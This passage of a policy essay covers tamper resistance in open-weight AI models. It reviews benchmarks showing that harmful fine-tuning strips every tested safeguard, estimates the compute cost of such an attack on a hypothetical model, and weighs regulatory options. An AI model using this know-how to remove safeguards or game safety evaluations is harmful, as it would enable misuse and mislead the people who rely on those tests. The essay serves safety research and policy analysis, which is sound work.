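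D is a rough measure. The knowledge questions are harmless, and a model that answers them well may still do badly at the dangerous tasks they stand in for, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. A model that guessed at random on four-option questions but complied with 95% of requests would score 0.24, even though it would be useless to an attacker. The trend with size is more informative than any single score, but it comes from only two model families, neither of which had special defences against fine-tuning.

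### Benchmarks of tamper resistance

TamperBench is the broadest attempt so far at a common test. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including five with special defences, against nine kinds of attack, two of which simulate harmless fine-tuning. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that stayed within the 10% limit on lost usefulness.

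Every model failed, with a worst score above 0.74 on the harmfulness scale. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model it protected scored only 18% on the general knowledge test before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. The team then made its own defended versions by applying seven defences to each of three models. None of these 21 versions withstood the full set of attacks while remaining useful.

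Larger models were no harder to attack. In a smaller experiment with 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 reached a score of 0.93 with 70 billion weights and 0.83 with 8 billion. Together with the Safety Gap results, this suggests that an attacker gets more knowledge from a larger model without needing more examples. However, Hossain and colleagues tried only two models above 8 billion weights, and they tested defences based on refusal rather than training on filtered data, the most durable approach known.

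TamperBench reports the worst outcome but not how long the model held out. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, argue that a model which stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails after 50, even if both end up equally harmful. They fine-tune each model for 500 steps, test it every 100 steps, and calculate

TRI = ∫ S(t) · C(t) dt

where t is the point reached in the run. S is safety, measured as the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model gets wrong, and C is its average accuracy on three general tests. TRI, the tamper resistance integral, is the area under the curve of S times C, and the published scores are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying the two means that a model cannot score well by being safe and useless.

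This method put TAR last of eleven models, with a score of 0.145. TAR was very safe throughout the run, but it had lost so much general ability that it scored lower than a model guessing at random on four-option questions would (0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19). A test of safety alone would have ranked it much higher. The top score, 0.358, went to Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence against tampering. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully chosen training data may explain this, but they did not test the idea.

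Each test used only 100 questions, so small differences in this ranking mean little, such as the gap between the best defended model (0.321) and a similar undefended one (0.316). The measure also gives credit for safety early in the run, although an attacker may care only about the end. A developer deciding whether to publish a model would need to see the whole curve, or at least its worst point, as well as the average.

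### Why a passed test is weak evidence

Evaluators can try only some of the attacks that an attacker could afford. As in the formula for tamper-resistant training, a(θ) stands for the weights after an attack and H for how harmful they are. Let T be the set of attacks that the evaluators try, and B the set of all attacks within the stated budget. Since T is part of B,

max H(a(θ)) over T ≤ max H(a(θ)) over B

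The most harmful result in a test is therefore a lower bound on what a determined actor could achieve with the same budget. Evaluators who break a safeguard for $100 have shown that $100 is enough, but if they fail, someone else may still succeed with the same budget by choosing better data or settings, as happened with TAR. Trying more combinations of data and settings improves the estimate, but no one can try them all. Casper and colleagues, some of whom also worked on TamperBench, add that researchers do not yet know which attacks a thorough test needs and which are redundant.

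This bound applies to the test score, and real harm could be lower because someone who gets good answers to biology questions still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. A test can therefore underestimate how easily an attacker can change a model and overestimate what the attacker can do with it.

A fixed official test would make developers' results easier to compare, but developers would also know exactly which attack their model has to survive. Hossain and colleagues provide some evidence that a defence adjusted to a known weak attack can still fail against a stronger one. They adjusted the settings of two defences to do well against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful training data. With one defence on Qwen3-8B, this lowered the harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After a full-strength attack, every model still scored at least 0.82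 with either defence, adjusted or not. If the weak attack had been the official test, a developer could have reported a low harmfulness score for a model with almost no protection against a serious attacker.

Adjusting a defence until it passes the required test is ordinary engineering, so the developer would not have to cheat. A better test could have a published budget, harmful ability and permitted loss of usefulness, but let independent evaluators choose the attack after studying the defence. Qi and colleagues recommend designing attacks for the particular defence for much the same reason. However, two teams with the same budget might reach different results, so a low score could reflect a strong safeguard or a weak team.

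## What researchers agree on and where they differ

In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) asked whether any technical method could stop people from fine-tuning a model for harmful purposes without also preventing harmless fine-tuning. They saw two possible approaches, which were to make harmful fine-tuning prohibitively expensive or to make the model resist learning from harmful data. Both were so new that nobody knew how robust they would be. Later that year, Qi and colleagues defeated TAR, one of the methods cited.

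Nobody has fully answered the question since. Training data filtering comes closest to meeting both conditions, because it slows down attackers trying to restore the missing knowledge without hindering most ordinary fine-tuning. In November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still reported "no consensus" about how to manage the risks of open-weight models, but this covers several separate questions, and researchers are nearly unanimous on some of them.

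### Four attempts at a common view

Four documents give a fair picture of specialist opinion. The broadest is the second *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio and colleagues wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The published list includes China but not the United States, although several of the writers work at American universities. The panel gave only technical feedback and did not endorse any policy.

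Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote the second document, the *Singapore Consensus*, after a conference in May 2026. Its contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. It sets out priorities for technical research and does not cover policy.

The other two documents reflect a narrower set of views. UK AISI rated the available techniques in its August 2025 guide to open-weight models, and described the ratings as the best guesses of researchers on its safeguards team. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and the developer Z.AI produced the November 2026 framework. It is more a proposal than a consensus, but it shows what a leading Chinese open-weight developer is willing to accept in writing.

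These four opinions are not independent, so some agreement between them is unsurprising. Stephen Casper, for example, was a lead writer of the Singapore document, helped write the international report, commented on the framework and worked on the main study of training data filtering. A lead writer of the Singapore document also contributed to the framework.

### Whether people can remove current safeguards

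Researchers agree that users can remove a model's safeguards by modifying it. UK AISI knows of no technique that guarantees safeguards will hold. Concordia AI and Z.AI write that current safeguards typically do not withstand the full range of changes a later user could make, and they cite research in which as few as ten unrelated training examples undid the effects of leading unlearning methods. Z.AI publishes open-weight models itself, so it had little to gain from admitting this.

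Researchers also agree on what follows from releasing a model's weights. In the Singapore document, to which researchers from Chinese and Western companies contributed, Bengio and colleagues write that open-weight models spread irreversibly and across borders. They conclude that managing the risk is in every country's interest, and that societies should prepare for misuse because prevention alone will not be enough.

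### Which methods work best

Researchers clearly favour training data filtering. UK AISI put it among its two most important techniques, along with audits in which the testers have full access to the weights, but warned that later research could change this judgement. A year later, the Singapore document described filtering as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". Concordia AI and Z.AI also call it one of the most durable defences available.

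This agreement rests on little evidence, though. The international report, the Singapore document and UK AISI's guide all repeat the tenfold advantage reported in *Deep Ignorance*, a study that UK AISI helped to run. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaker effects in their own models. In the Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not know which abilities filtering can remove, or how to filter well at the scale of modern training sets. A good filter, they add, has to work in many languages. They also suggest that competing companies share filters for material such as bioweapon protocols, since no developer benefits from having it in the training data.

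Researchers differ on whether filtering weakens a model's useful abilities. Concordia AI and Z.AI report no loss of performance on unrelated tasks, while Bengio and colleagues caution in the international report that filtering may also reduce beneficial abilities. Both can be right, since any losses may be limited to closely related work such as vaccine research.

Researchers agree less about unlearning, the second-ranked method. The Singapore contributors want more research into unlearning that withstands fine-tuning, though they accept that past attempts have mostly struggled. Concordia AI and Z.AI doubt that even successful unlearning would be enough, because a capable model can use the missing information if someone supplies it in a prompt. They point out that filtering has the same weakness, so this is more a reason to combine methods than to abandon one of them.

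A smaller disagreement concerns methods for tracing altered copies back to the original model, for example by hiding an identifying pattern in the weights. UK AISI thinks the main obstacle is getting the sites that host models to adopt these methods. The international report treats the technique itself as unfinished, since researchers have not worked out how to make the patterns survive changes to the model.

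### How to test a safeguard

All four documents support testing what a model can do after someone has deliberately retrained it for harm. Although the international report makes no policy recommendations, Bengio and colleagues write in it that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers should not release open-weight models without both the usual tests and additional ones that account for fine-tuning. According to the Singapore document, few developers do this, and it is unclear how to estimate a model's worst behaviour under realistic attacks.

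The field lacks a standard definition of the attacker. Concordia AI and Z.AI describe four levels: ordinary users who rely on published tools, skilled developers with a single server, professional engineering teams, and groups with resources comparable to the developer's own. Their framework is more specific than the European Code of Practice, but it does not give a number of examples, hours or dollars for any level.

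Concordia AI and Z.AI also claim too much for tests that modify the model. They write that ordinary testing gives only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, whereas simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds". Tampering may well reveal more than prompting could, but it too gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

Their advice on repeating tests is more useful. They want developers to retest the affected parts of a model whenever its training data, training methods, access to tools or form of release changes, because earlier results may no longer apply.

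### How much resistance is enough

The four documents share hardly any common ground on this question. None of them specifies how many steps, examples or dollars a safeguard should withstand. Concordia AI and Z.AI observe that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models, and the Singapore contributors list agreed thresholds among the needs common to every area of their agenda.

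The framework weighs four factors together. Three determine how much danger a release creates: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and what it can do after a well-resourced attacker has retrained it. The fourth is how much harm a society can absorb, which depends partly on its cyber defences and whether companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. Under the framework, a release is unacceptable when the danger exceeds what the society can absorb. Concordia AI and Z.AI offer no units for any of the four factors and ask for an overall judgement.

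Under this method, the same model could be acceptable in a well-prepared country and unacceptable in a poorly prepared one. A developer cannot publish weights in only one country, since anyone can copy the files across a border. The framework does not settle whether to judge a release by the developer's home country, the average across countries, or the most vulnerable place the model will reach.

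It then sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable even after harmful fine-tuning | Full release of the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with mitigations by developers and hosting sites | Restricted or gradual release |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, such as one for biological or cyber threats | Suspended until re-evaluation |

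A model in the green zone needs no tamper resistance, which is similar to OpenAI's reasoning for gpt-oss. Durable safeguards matter most in the yellow zone, where Concordia AI and Z.AI admit that estimates of the remaining risk are especially uncertain, so they set a lower capability threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones. The lower threshold gives the developer a margin for error without requiring anyone to measure how long a safeguard lasts, but nobody has shown how large the margin should be.

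### Whether to release a capable model without durable safeguards

The documents agree more closely about the most and least dangerous models. UK AISI lists keeping the weights of high-risk models private as one of its techniques and considers it a strong defence. Concordia AI and Z.AI would suspend the release of any model in the red zone. For models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, the international report accepts that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

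Between these extremes, the Singapore contributors describe a trade-off that better safeguards would only partly resolve. Some models might enable severe misuse if their weights were released, even with safeguards, while others might concentrate too much power or hold back science if their developers kept them closed.

The question has become more urgent because the models in the middle are improving. Bengio and colleagues write in the Singapore document that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse, and that others are about to release similarly capable models with open weights. They think a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible "within months or years", though this is a forecast of what is possible, not what is likely. The harms they can already document are different and include cyberattacks and a sharp rise in fake sexual images of real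 people, which they attribute partly to openly available video models.

### The marginal-risk argument

People who favour release often argue that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds, rather than by total risk. They say that withholding a model that adds little risk prevents little harm and deprives people of its benefits. Concordia AI and Z.AI accept this reasoning and would base the amount of testing on marginal risk. Models ahead of the best hosted models would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, those at the same level would get standardised tests, and those well behind would get lighter checks.

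The argument is sound for a single release if someone has measured the alternatives. Concordia AI and Z.AI note that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with existing tools. Bengio and colleagues write in the international report that a model's effect on risk once people are using it is hard to estimate, because it depends heavily on the circumstances.

The risk an open-weight model adds also depends on which existing models it is compared with. If the only equally capable models are hosted ones with strong safeguards, an open-weight model adds a great deal of risk, even though it adds nothing to what AI can do. The framework's lighter checks for models well behind the best hosted ones therefore have a gap, because such a model could still be the most dangerous one that people can use without supervision.

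A series of releases creates another difficulty. Let Rₙ be the total risk after n releases and mₙ the marginal risk of the latest one, so that mₙ = Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁. Adding up the releases gives

Rₙ − R₀ = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ

If a regulator approves any release that adds no more than one unit of risk, twenty releases could each pass and together add 20 units, an increase the regulator might have refused in a single release. Concordia AI and Z.AI suggest that developers periodically review the cumulative trend in risk as well as each new model. A fixed limit on total risk would solve the problem more directly, but it would require an agreed threshold, and none exists.

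### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026 the argument moved from research papers into politics. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that US officials had been considering action against Chinese open-weight models, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions on their developers. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed within days even though they sell mostly hosted models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including EleutherAI, which had worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so an organisation can support open weights and still care about safeguards.

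The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control and altered versions are hard to trace. They oppose a ban for two main reasons. First, attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Second, outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop protections, whereas a closed model can fail in ways they cannot detect. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", but do not describe a model that would be too dangerous to release.

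Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He thinks banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable ones. He says the testing would have to include China to be effective, and he thinks this is possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

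The two sides are closer than the missing signature suggests, since neither wants a ban and the signatories call for rigorous evaluation. They differ on whether the government should make testing a condition of release. Both have commercial interests in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to organisations that run their own models, and Anthropic sells access to hosted models that compete with free ones. Amodei denies that he is trying to protect Anthropic's business.

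### Whether open access helps defenders more than attackers

Amodei rejects the idea that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The signatories made a slightly weaker claim than the one he rejects. They wrote that open models strengthen defence and that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. They and Amodei still disagree, because their case against restrictions depends heavily on the benefit to defenders.

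His main example is biology. He worries that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce COVID-19 vaccines. In the international report, Bengio and colleagues give this some support. They cite a study that suggests attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it, but they regard the overall balance between attack and defence as unsettled.

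The signatories have a stronger case in cybersecurity. A defender who finds a flaw can sometimes repair it within days and use the same model to search for the next one. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 during a security breach. But a repair protects only the organisations that install it, and many are slow to do so. Some defenders could get similar help from vetted-access programmes for hosted models. Open weights matter most to defenders who cannot join such a programme or cannot send their data to another company.

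The comparison with open-source software only partly supports the signatories, because nobody can yet read a model's weights the way programmers read source code to find and correct a faulty line. But outside researchers needed open-weight models to run most of the fine-tuning experiments on safeguards, so openness has helped reveal the weaknesses that critics now cite.

### What experiments could settle

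Some of these disputes concern facts, and researchers could make progress on them with studies that are expensive but not mysterious.

| Disputed question | A study that would help | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Does filtering still work in the largest models? | Train matched large models with and without the material, then try to restore it in both | How much useful knowledge to give up |
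| Do stress tests predict what attackers can do? | Give several independent teams the same model and budget, and compare their best results | Which attacker a safeguard should withstand |
| How much does an open-weight model help a novice? | Compare novices who use it with others who have only a search engine or a hosted model | How much extra help is tolerable |
| Do cyber defenders gain more than attackers? | After a release, compare how fast organisations repair flaws with how fast attackers exploit them | Whether gains for some justify losses for others |

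Researchers cannot settle other factual questions. No experiment can establish how many people would attempt a biological attack if a model made it easier, and a few years without an attack after a release would reveal little about an event that might happen once in a century. Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to decide whether open models favour attackers. Such testing can measure a model's capabilities, but the balance between attack and defence also depends on who uses the model and how quickly others respond.

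Governments that agree on the facts could still disagree about whether to allow a model's release. In a hypothetical case, two governments both estimate that a release will save 100 lives through cheaper medical research and has a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected loss is 10 lives, so a government that considers only the expected numbers of lives saved and lost would allow the release. A government that puts more weight on avoiding catastrophes could reasonably refuse it on the same evidence. It might also object that the people who would die had no say in the decision and might live in a country that gained nothing from the research.

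## Whether a law can require protection without an agreed method

A government that wants safeguards to survive release has to write a requirement that developers can follow and officials can enforce. Sceptics have an argument that this is not yet possible for open-weight models:

1. A legal duty needs a test of compliance.
2. Researchers have agreed on no technique and no test for open-weight models.
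3. Developers and regulators will therefore apply different standards.
4. So a mandate would bring legal uncertainty and uneven protection.

Each premise contains some truth, but American law has handled similar gaps before, with mixed results.

### Reasonable security without a checklist

The claim that a duty needs a test can mean either that a developer must be able to check its compliance before release, or only that a court must be able to decide afterwards whether it complied. Much of the law works with only the second, weaker requirement. For example, drivers have a duty to take care, although no statute lists every careful manoeuvre.

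Data-security law in the United States works similarly. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and the Commission has used it for two decades against companies that protect customers' data badly. California and several other states require "reasonable" security without giving a full list of measures.

The hotel company Wyndham challenged this approach. Hackers broke into its computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and took the payment-card details of more than 619,000 customers. According to the FTC, Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text and allowed passwords that were easy to guess. The company replied that nobody had told it what security the law required. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected that defence. The test under the statute is whether the harm a practice causes outweighs its benefits, and the judges thought Wyndham could have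 applied that test to its own security, at least after the second break-in.

Three years later another appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to adopt a reasonably designed security programme. The court found that the order did not require LabMD to do, or stop doing, anything specific, so no judge could have determined whether the laboratory had obeyed. The FTC then began to write more specific orders that required measures such as encryption. A vague duty can therefore be valid in a statute but unenforceable when a regulator orders one company to meet it.

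A requirement of "reasonable" protection works fairly well in data security because the field has many known precautions. A company that stores card numbers unencrypted, for example, has failed to take one that is cheap and effective. Developers of open-weight models have no comparable list of precautions.

### A limit set before the technology was ready

In 1970, Congress set limits on car exhaust that no manufacturer could yet meet in a mass-produced car, and it did not name a device that would meet them. The Clean Air Act amendments of that year required cars of the 1975 model year to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides due a year later. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could grant a year's delay if manufacturers had tried in good faith and the technology was not available.

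The EPA refused in 1972 to delay the emission limits for cars, the manufacturers sued, and a federal appeals court told the agency to reconsider. The judges feared that wrongly refusing a delay, which might halt car production, would do more damage than wrongly granting one. The agency granted the delay in 1973 but set interim limits, and most new American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters. After more delays, the full limits took effect in 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide, and Congress relaxed the one for nitrogen oxides.

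So the law did push manufacturers to adopt the technology, though they met the original limits five or six years late. The law also had an advantage that one on open-weight models would lack. The EPA could put any car through the same simulated drive and measure its emissions, and the limits had to hold for 50,000 miles.

| | Agreed measure | Known techniques | Correction after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
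| Data security | None | Many | The company repairs its systems |
| Car emissions in 1970 | Grams per mile on a fixed test | None ready for mass production | The EPA orders a recall |
| Open-weight safeguards | None | None that lasts against a determined attacker | The developer cannot recall the copies |

Companies knew what precautions to take, so data-security law could work without an agreed measure. The Clean Air Act could work without a proven technique because everyone knew what to measure. Open-weight developers have neither an agreed measure nor a proven technique, so neither precedent shows that a duty would work for them.

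The comparison with cars also fails because delay has different effects. A car that exceeded its emissions limit polluted until someone repaired or scrapped it. If a regulator gives a developer a year to find a better safeguard and lets it publish a poorly protected model in the meantime, the model remains available after the year ends.

People who want to remove a model's safeguard study it and share what they learn, so a model that passes a test in January may fail it in June with the same weights. Catalytic converters don't have this problem, because exhaust gas doesn't adapt to them. Data thieves do adapt, but the organizations they target can change their systems in response.

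### How much the lack of agreement matters

Researchers have not agreed on a method, but they largely agree that several measures are not enough, including refusal training alone and tests that never retrain the model. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported running harmful fine-tuning tests before releasing it. A court could find a developer careless for releasing a very capable model without such a test, even if experts still disagreed about which test was best.

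The developer might reply that almost nobody else runs the test. American courts have been wary of that defence since a 1932 case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. Like most tugs at the time, they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. The judges held the owners responsible anyway, because a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device. But radios were effective, and a court would find it harder to blame a developer for leaving out a safeguard that might not have helped.

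Legislators often call for technical measures before the tools are ready. Reuel and colleagues give the example of watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Policymakers in several countries have taken up the idea, although it is unclear whether current methods would achieve what they want.

Companies already apply different standards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish model weights. One company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. But the paper describes a largely voluntary system, so a legal mandate would not be the original cause of these differences.

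A regulator can also impose a common standard before researchers agree on one. The EU set its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ calculations, although nobody has proved that the risk begins there, and developers can work out whether they exceed it. Such a threshold allows the law to be applied consistently, but it does not necessarily provide protection.

The argument is therefore strongest against a duty that specifies neither the measure nor the level. Under such a duty, a cautious company might withhold a harmless model, while a less cautious one might bet that nobody can prove a breach. Specifying both removes much of the uncertainty, but the law may specify them wrongly.

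### Six rules for one model

Suppose a company wants to publish Larch, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights. Without its safeguards, Larch could give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. In an outside test, the safeguards withstood 5,000 steps of harmful fine-tuning and then failed.

That is roughly ten times what outside testers usually find for defences added after training. It is still cheap to overcome. With 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, and the same assumptions about chips and prices as in the earlier illustration, the attack takes

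Tokens: 5,000 × 16 × 2,048 ≈ 1.64 × 10⁸

Operations: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.64 × 10⁸) ≈ 6.9 × 10¹⁹

Time: 6.9 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 172,000 seconds, or 48 chip-hours

At $3 per chip-hour, the computing costs a little over $140. Data, failed attempts and expertise would add to that.

| Rule | What Larch's developer must do | What the regulator can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Named technique | Filter listed material out of the training data | Records, software and samples of the data |
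| Performance level | Keep harmful ability below a set score after a set attack | The score, by repeating the test |
| Reasonable care | Take the precautions a careful developer would take | Documents and the cost of alternatives, usually after harm |
| State of the art | Use the best measures known at the time | How Larch compares with published methods |
| Testing and disclosure | Retrain Larch for harm and publish the results | Whether the tests took place and the report is accurate |
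| Conditions on release | Keep the weights private until it has met the conditions | The model itself, while the developer has the only copies |

A rule that requires a named technique is the easiest to check, but it can easily miss its purpose. If the rule required filtering, a developer could run a weak filter, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and comply with little effect on what the model knows. Larch would fail if its resistance came from another method, while a filtered model that lasted 50 steps would pass. Legislators would also have to amend the rule whenever a better technique appeared.

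**Performance level.** Larch passes if the law requires 5,000 steps and fails if it requires 10,000, and the research doesn't show which number is right. A limit in dollars would be more meaningful than one in steps, but falling computing prices would make the same limit weaker each year. Developers could also design for the official test. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars, using software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The company admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars had the software.

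**Reasonable care.** American courts sometimes explain this duty with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A precaution is required if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking it, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. For a precaution that only reduces the probability, P becomes the size of the reduction.

Suppose a stronger filter for Larch would cost $2 million and halve the chance of an attack that causes $10 billion of damage. If the chance without the filter is one in 1,000, the filter prevents an expected loss of $5 million, and reasonable care requires it. If the chance is one in 10,000, the filter prevents an expected loss of $500,000, and the developer may leave it out. Experts' estimates of this chance could easily differ by a factor of ten. A court would probably decide which estimate to accept only after an attack, when it could order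 compensation for victims but could not withdraw the model.

Under a rule requiring state-of-the-art protection, Larch has a good case, because few known methods protect better than its own. It would have to explain why it had not matched the models trained on filtered data in *Deep Ignorance*, which still substantially resisted tampering after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, though those models were much smaller. The rule could fail to protect the model simply because the best available safeguard costs $140 to remove. If someone finds a much better method six months after release, Larch can use it only in the next version.

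A testing and disclosure rule does not depend on an agreed level of protection. Larch's developer would publish the number of steps, the approximate cost, the abilities tested and the point of failure, leaving out details that would help an attacker. A regulator could repeat the test and punish false statements. But the rule would not stop a developer from honestly reporting that its safeguards lasted ten steps and then publishing the weights. The rule's main benefit may come later, when comparable reports from many developers would give regulators a basis for setting a level.

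**Conditions on release.** A regulator could first assess what Larch can do without its safeguards. If the model were harmless without them, their durability would hardly matter. Because it is dangerous without them, the regulator could require the company to keep it hosted or release it in stages. This rule applies before the harm becomes irreversible, but it depends on evaluators finding the dangerous abilities in time. It also gives officials considerable power over what companies may publish.

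### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) combined several of these rules in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish the results, and begin regular reviews by an independent evaluator within six months after the law is enacted.

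One of the options Anthropic offers for blocking dangerous models would let a government agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, and not on its own assessment of the risk. Another listed violation is a finding by the developer or the evaluator that the models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophe, even with their safeguards active.

For Larch, the result depends on what "as deployed" means. The published files have working safeguards and might pass, but they would not pass after someone spent $140 on retraining to remove those safeguards. The framework does not treat open-weight models separately, so legislators who used this wording would need to specify whether evaluators should retrain the model first. Another proposed remedy, restricting the use of a model already deployed, would not affect downloaded copies.

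### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability or penalties if it meets certain conditions. Since 2018, for example, an Ohio business that follows a recognised security framework has been able to use that as a defence if sued over a data breach. A similar safe harbour for open-weight developers would also need a recognised framework, but no standard has been agreed.

A law could avoid this problem by basing developers' protection on what a model is for. Gomes describes a 2025 proposal from the R Street Institute, a think tank, to give developers of lower-risk open models, such as educational tools, broad protection when other people misuse those models. That would reassure many small developers, but it would not settle how the law should treat a model like Larch.

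The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes a different bargain, under which companies that used a protection from antitrust law would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. The leading American companies want this protection so that they can cooperate on security threats, including distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to copy a stronger one. The protection would cover that cooperation, but not claims from people harmed by misuse.

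Under this bargain, openness counts as a public benefit, but release still depends on safety. Evaluators are also left to decide what counts as passing. A schedule could pressure them, since each failed evaluation would delay a release that customers expected. A company could reduce the risk by openly releasing an older model, especially if comparable ones were already free to download.

Under Anthropic's framework, complying with a federal law would give a developer no immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability under state law. Developers would have a reason to do more than the regulator asked, but less certainty about when they had done enough. While the tests remain this uncertain, there is a good case that passing them should not excuse a developer who knew of a serious weakness.

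### Whether a strict duty is a ban

Some critics think that strict conditions would effectively ban open weights. In Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Mike Masnick accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. He compares open models to Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, and expects that American restrictions would lead developers to build the next generation of software on foreign models. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner makes a similar argument and opposes any requirement for federal permission to publish weights.

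The critics are right about a duty to make safeguards permanent. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so such a duty would ban every open-weight model it covered. A law could instead require safeguards to withstand a stated amount of fine-tuning, which would ban only the models that failed. If the law applied only to dangerous models, it would not affect most developers.

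Legal scholars Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein made this distinction about California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They accepted that a developer probably could not take the precautions then in the bill and also release the model's weights. But the bill required those precautions only if the developer could not certify that the model lacked extremely hazardous abilities.

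A strict duty would ban publishing Larch's weights, but not offering the model through a hosted service. Supporters of such a duty should admit this and defend it.

The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* gives reasons to doubt that a ban would do more good than harm. A person who wants to build a biological weapon also needs practical skill, materials, equipment and a laboratory. Closed models can provide much of the same text, and foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States does. These points weaken the case for treating every capable open model as a weapons threat. They apply less well to cyberattacks, where the code a model writes can be most of what an attacker needs. Foreign open models also do not help someone who wants an ability that none of them has yet.

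*Responsibility follows control*, a blog post, compares AI rules with the layered rules for cars, drivers and bars. It says that blocking a release is a much stronger step than setting safety standards, and that governments should rarely do it. That seems a sensible default, but a regulator who waits for overwhelming evidence may get it only after the weights are public.

### Whether a weak duty gives false assurance

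A weak duty could do harm if people took compliance as proof of safety. Larch might receive a certificate of tamper resistance, and a hospital or a minister might not realise that someone could undo the protection for $140. Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tests could encourage developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. The TamperBench experiment with a weak attack suggests that a poor official test could have the same effect.

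Some people consider any review of open models pointless because users can remove the safeguards within minutes. An article in Tech Policy Press disagrees, arguing that any reason for government supervision of closed models also applies to open ones. The objection is strongest against a review that tests only the model as released. A review can still show much of the danger if evaluators remove the safeguards before testing.

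More precise certificates would prevent some misunderstandings. Larch's certificate could state that its safeguards withstood 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, which cost about $140 in computing, and that the test covered only biology. This would be less useful for marketing, but buyers would know what they were getting. In the United States, the FTC can act against deceptive claims under existing law, so a company that called Larch "tamper-proof" would be taking a legal risk.

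A regulator could still require a weak safeguard to prevent accidents or casual misuse, if it justified the rule on those grounds alone.

### The free-speech question

In the United States, a developer could also argue that a limit on publishing weights violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether weights are speech.

The dispute goes back to a 1990s case over export controls, which required Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, to get the government's permission to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court sided with him, reasoning that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. It expressly left open the status of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled first.

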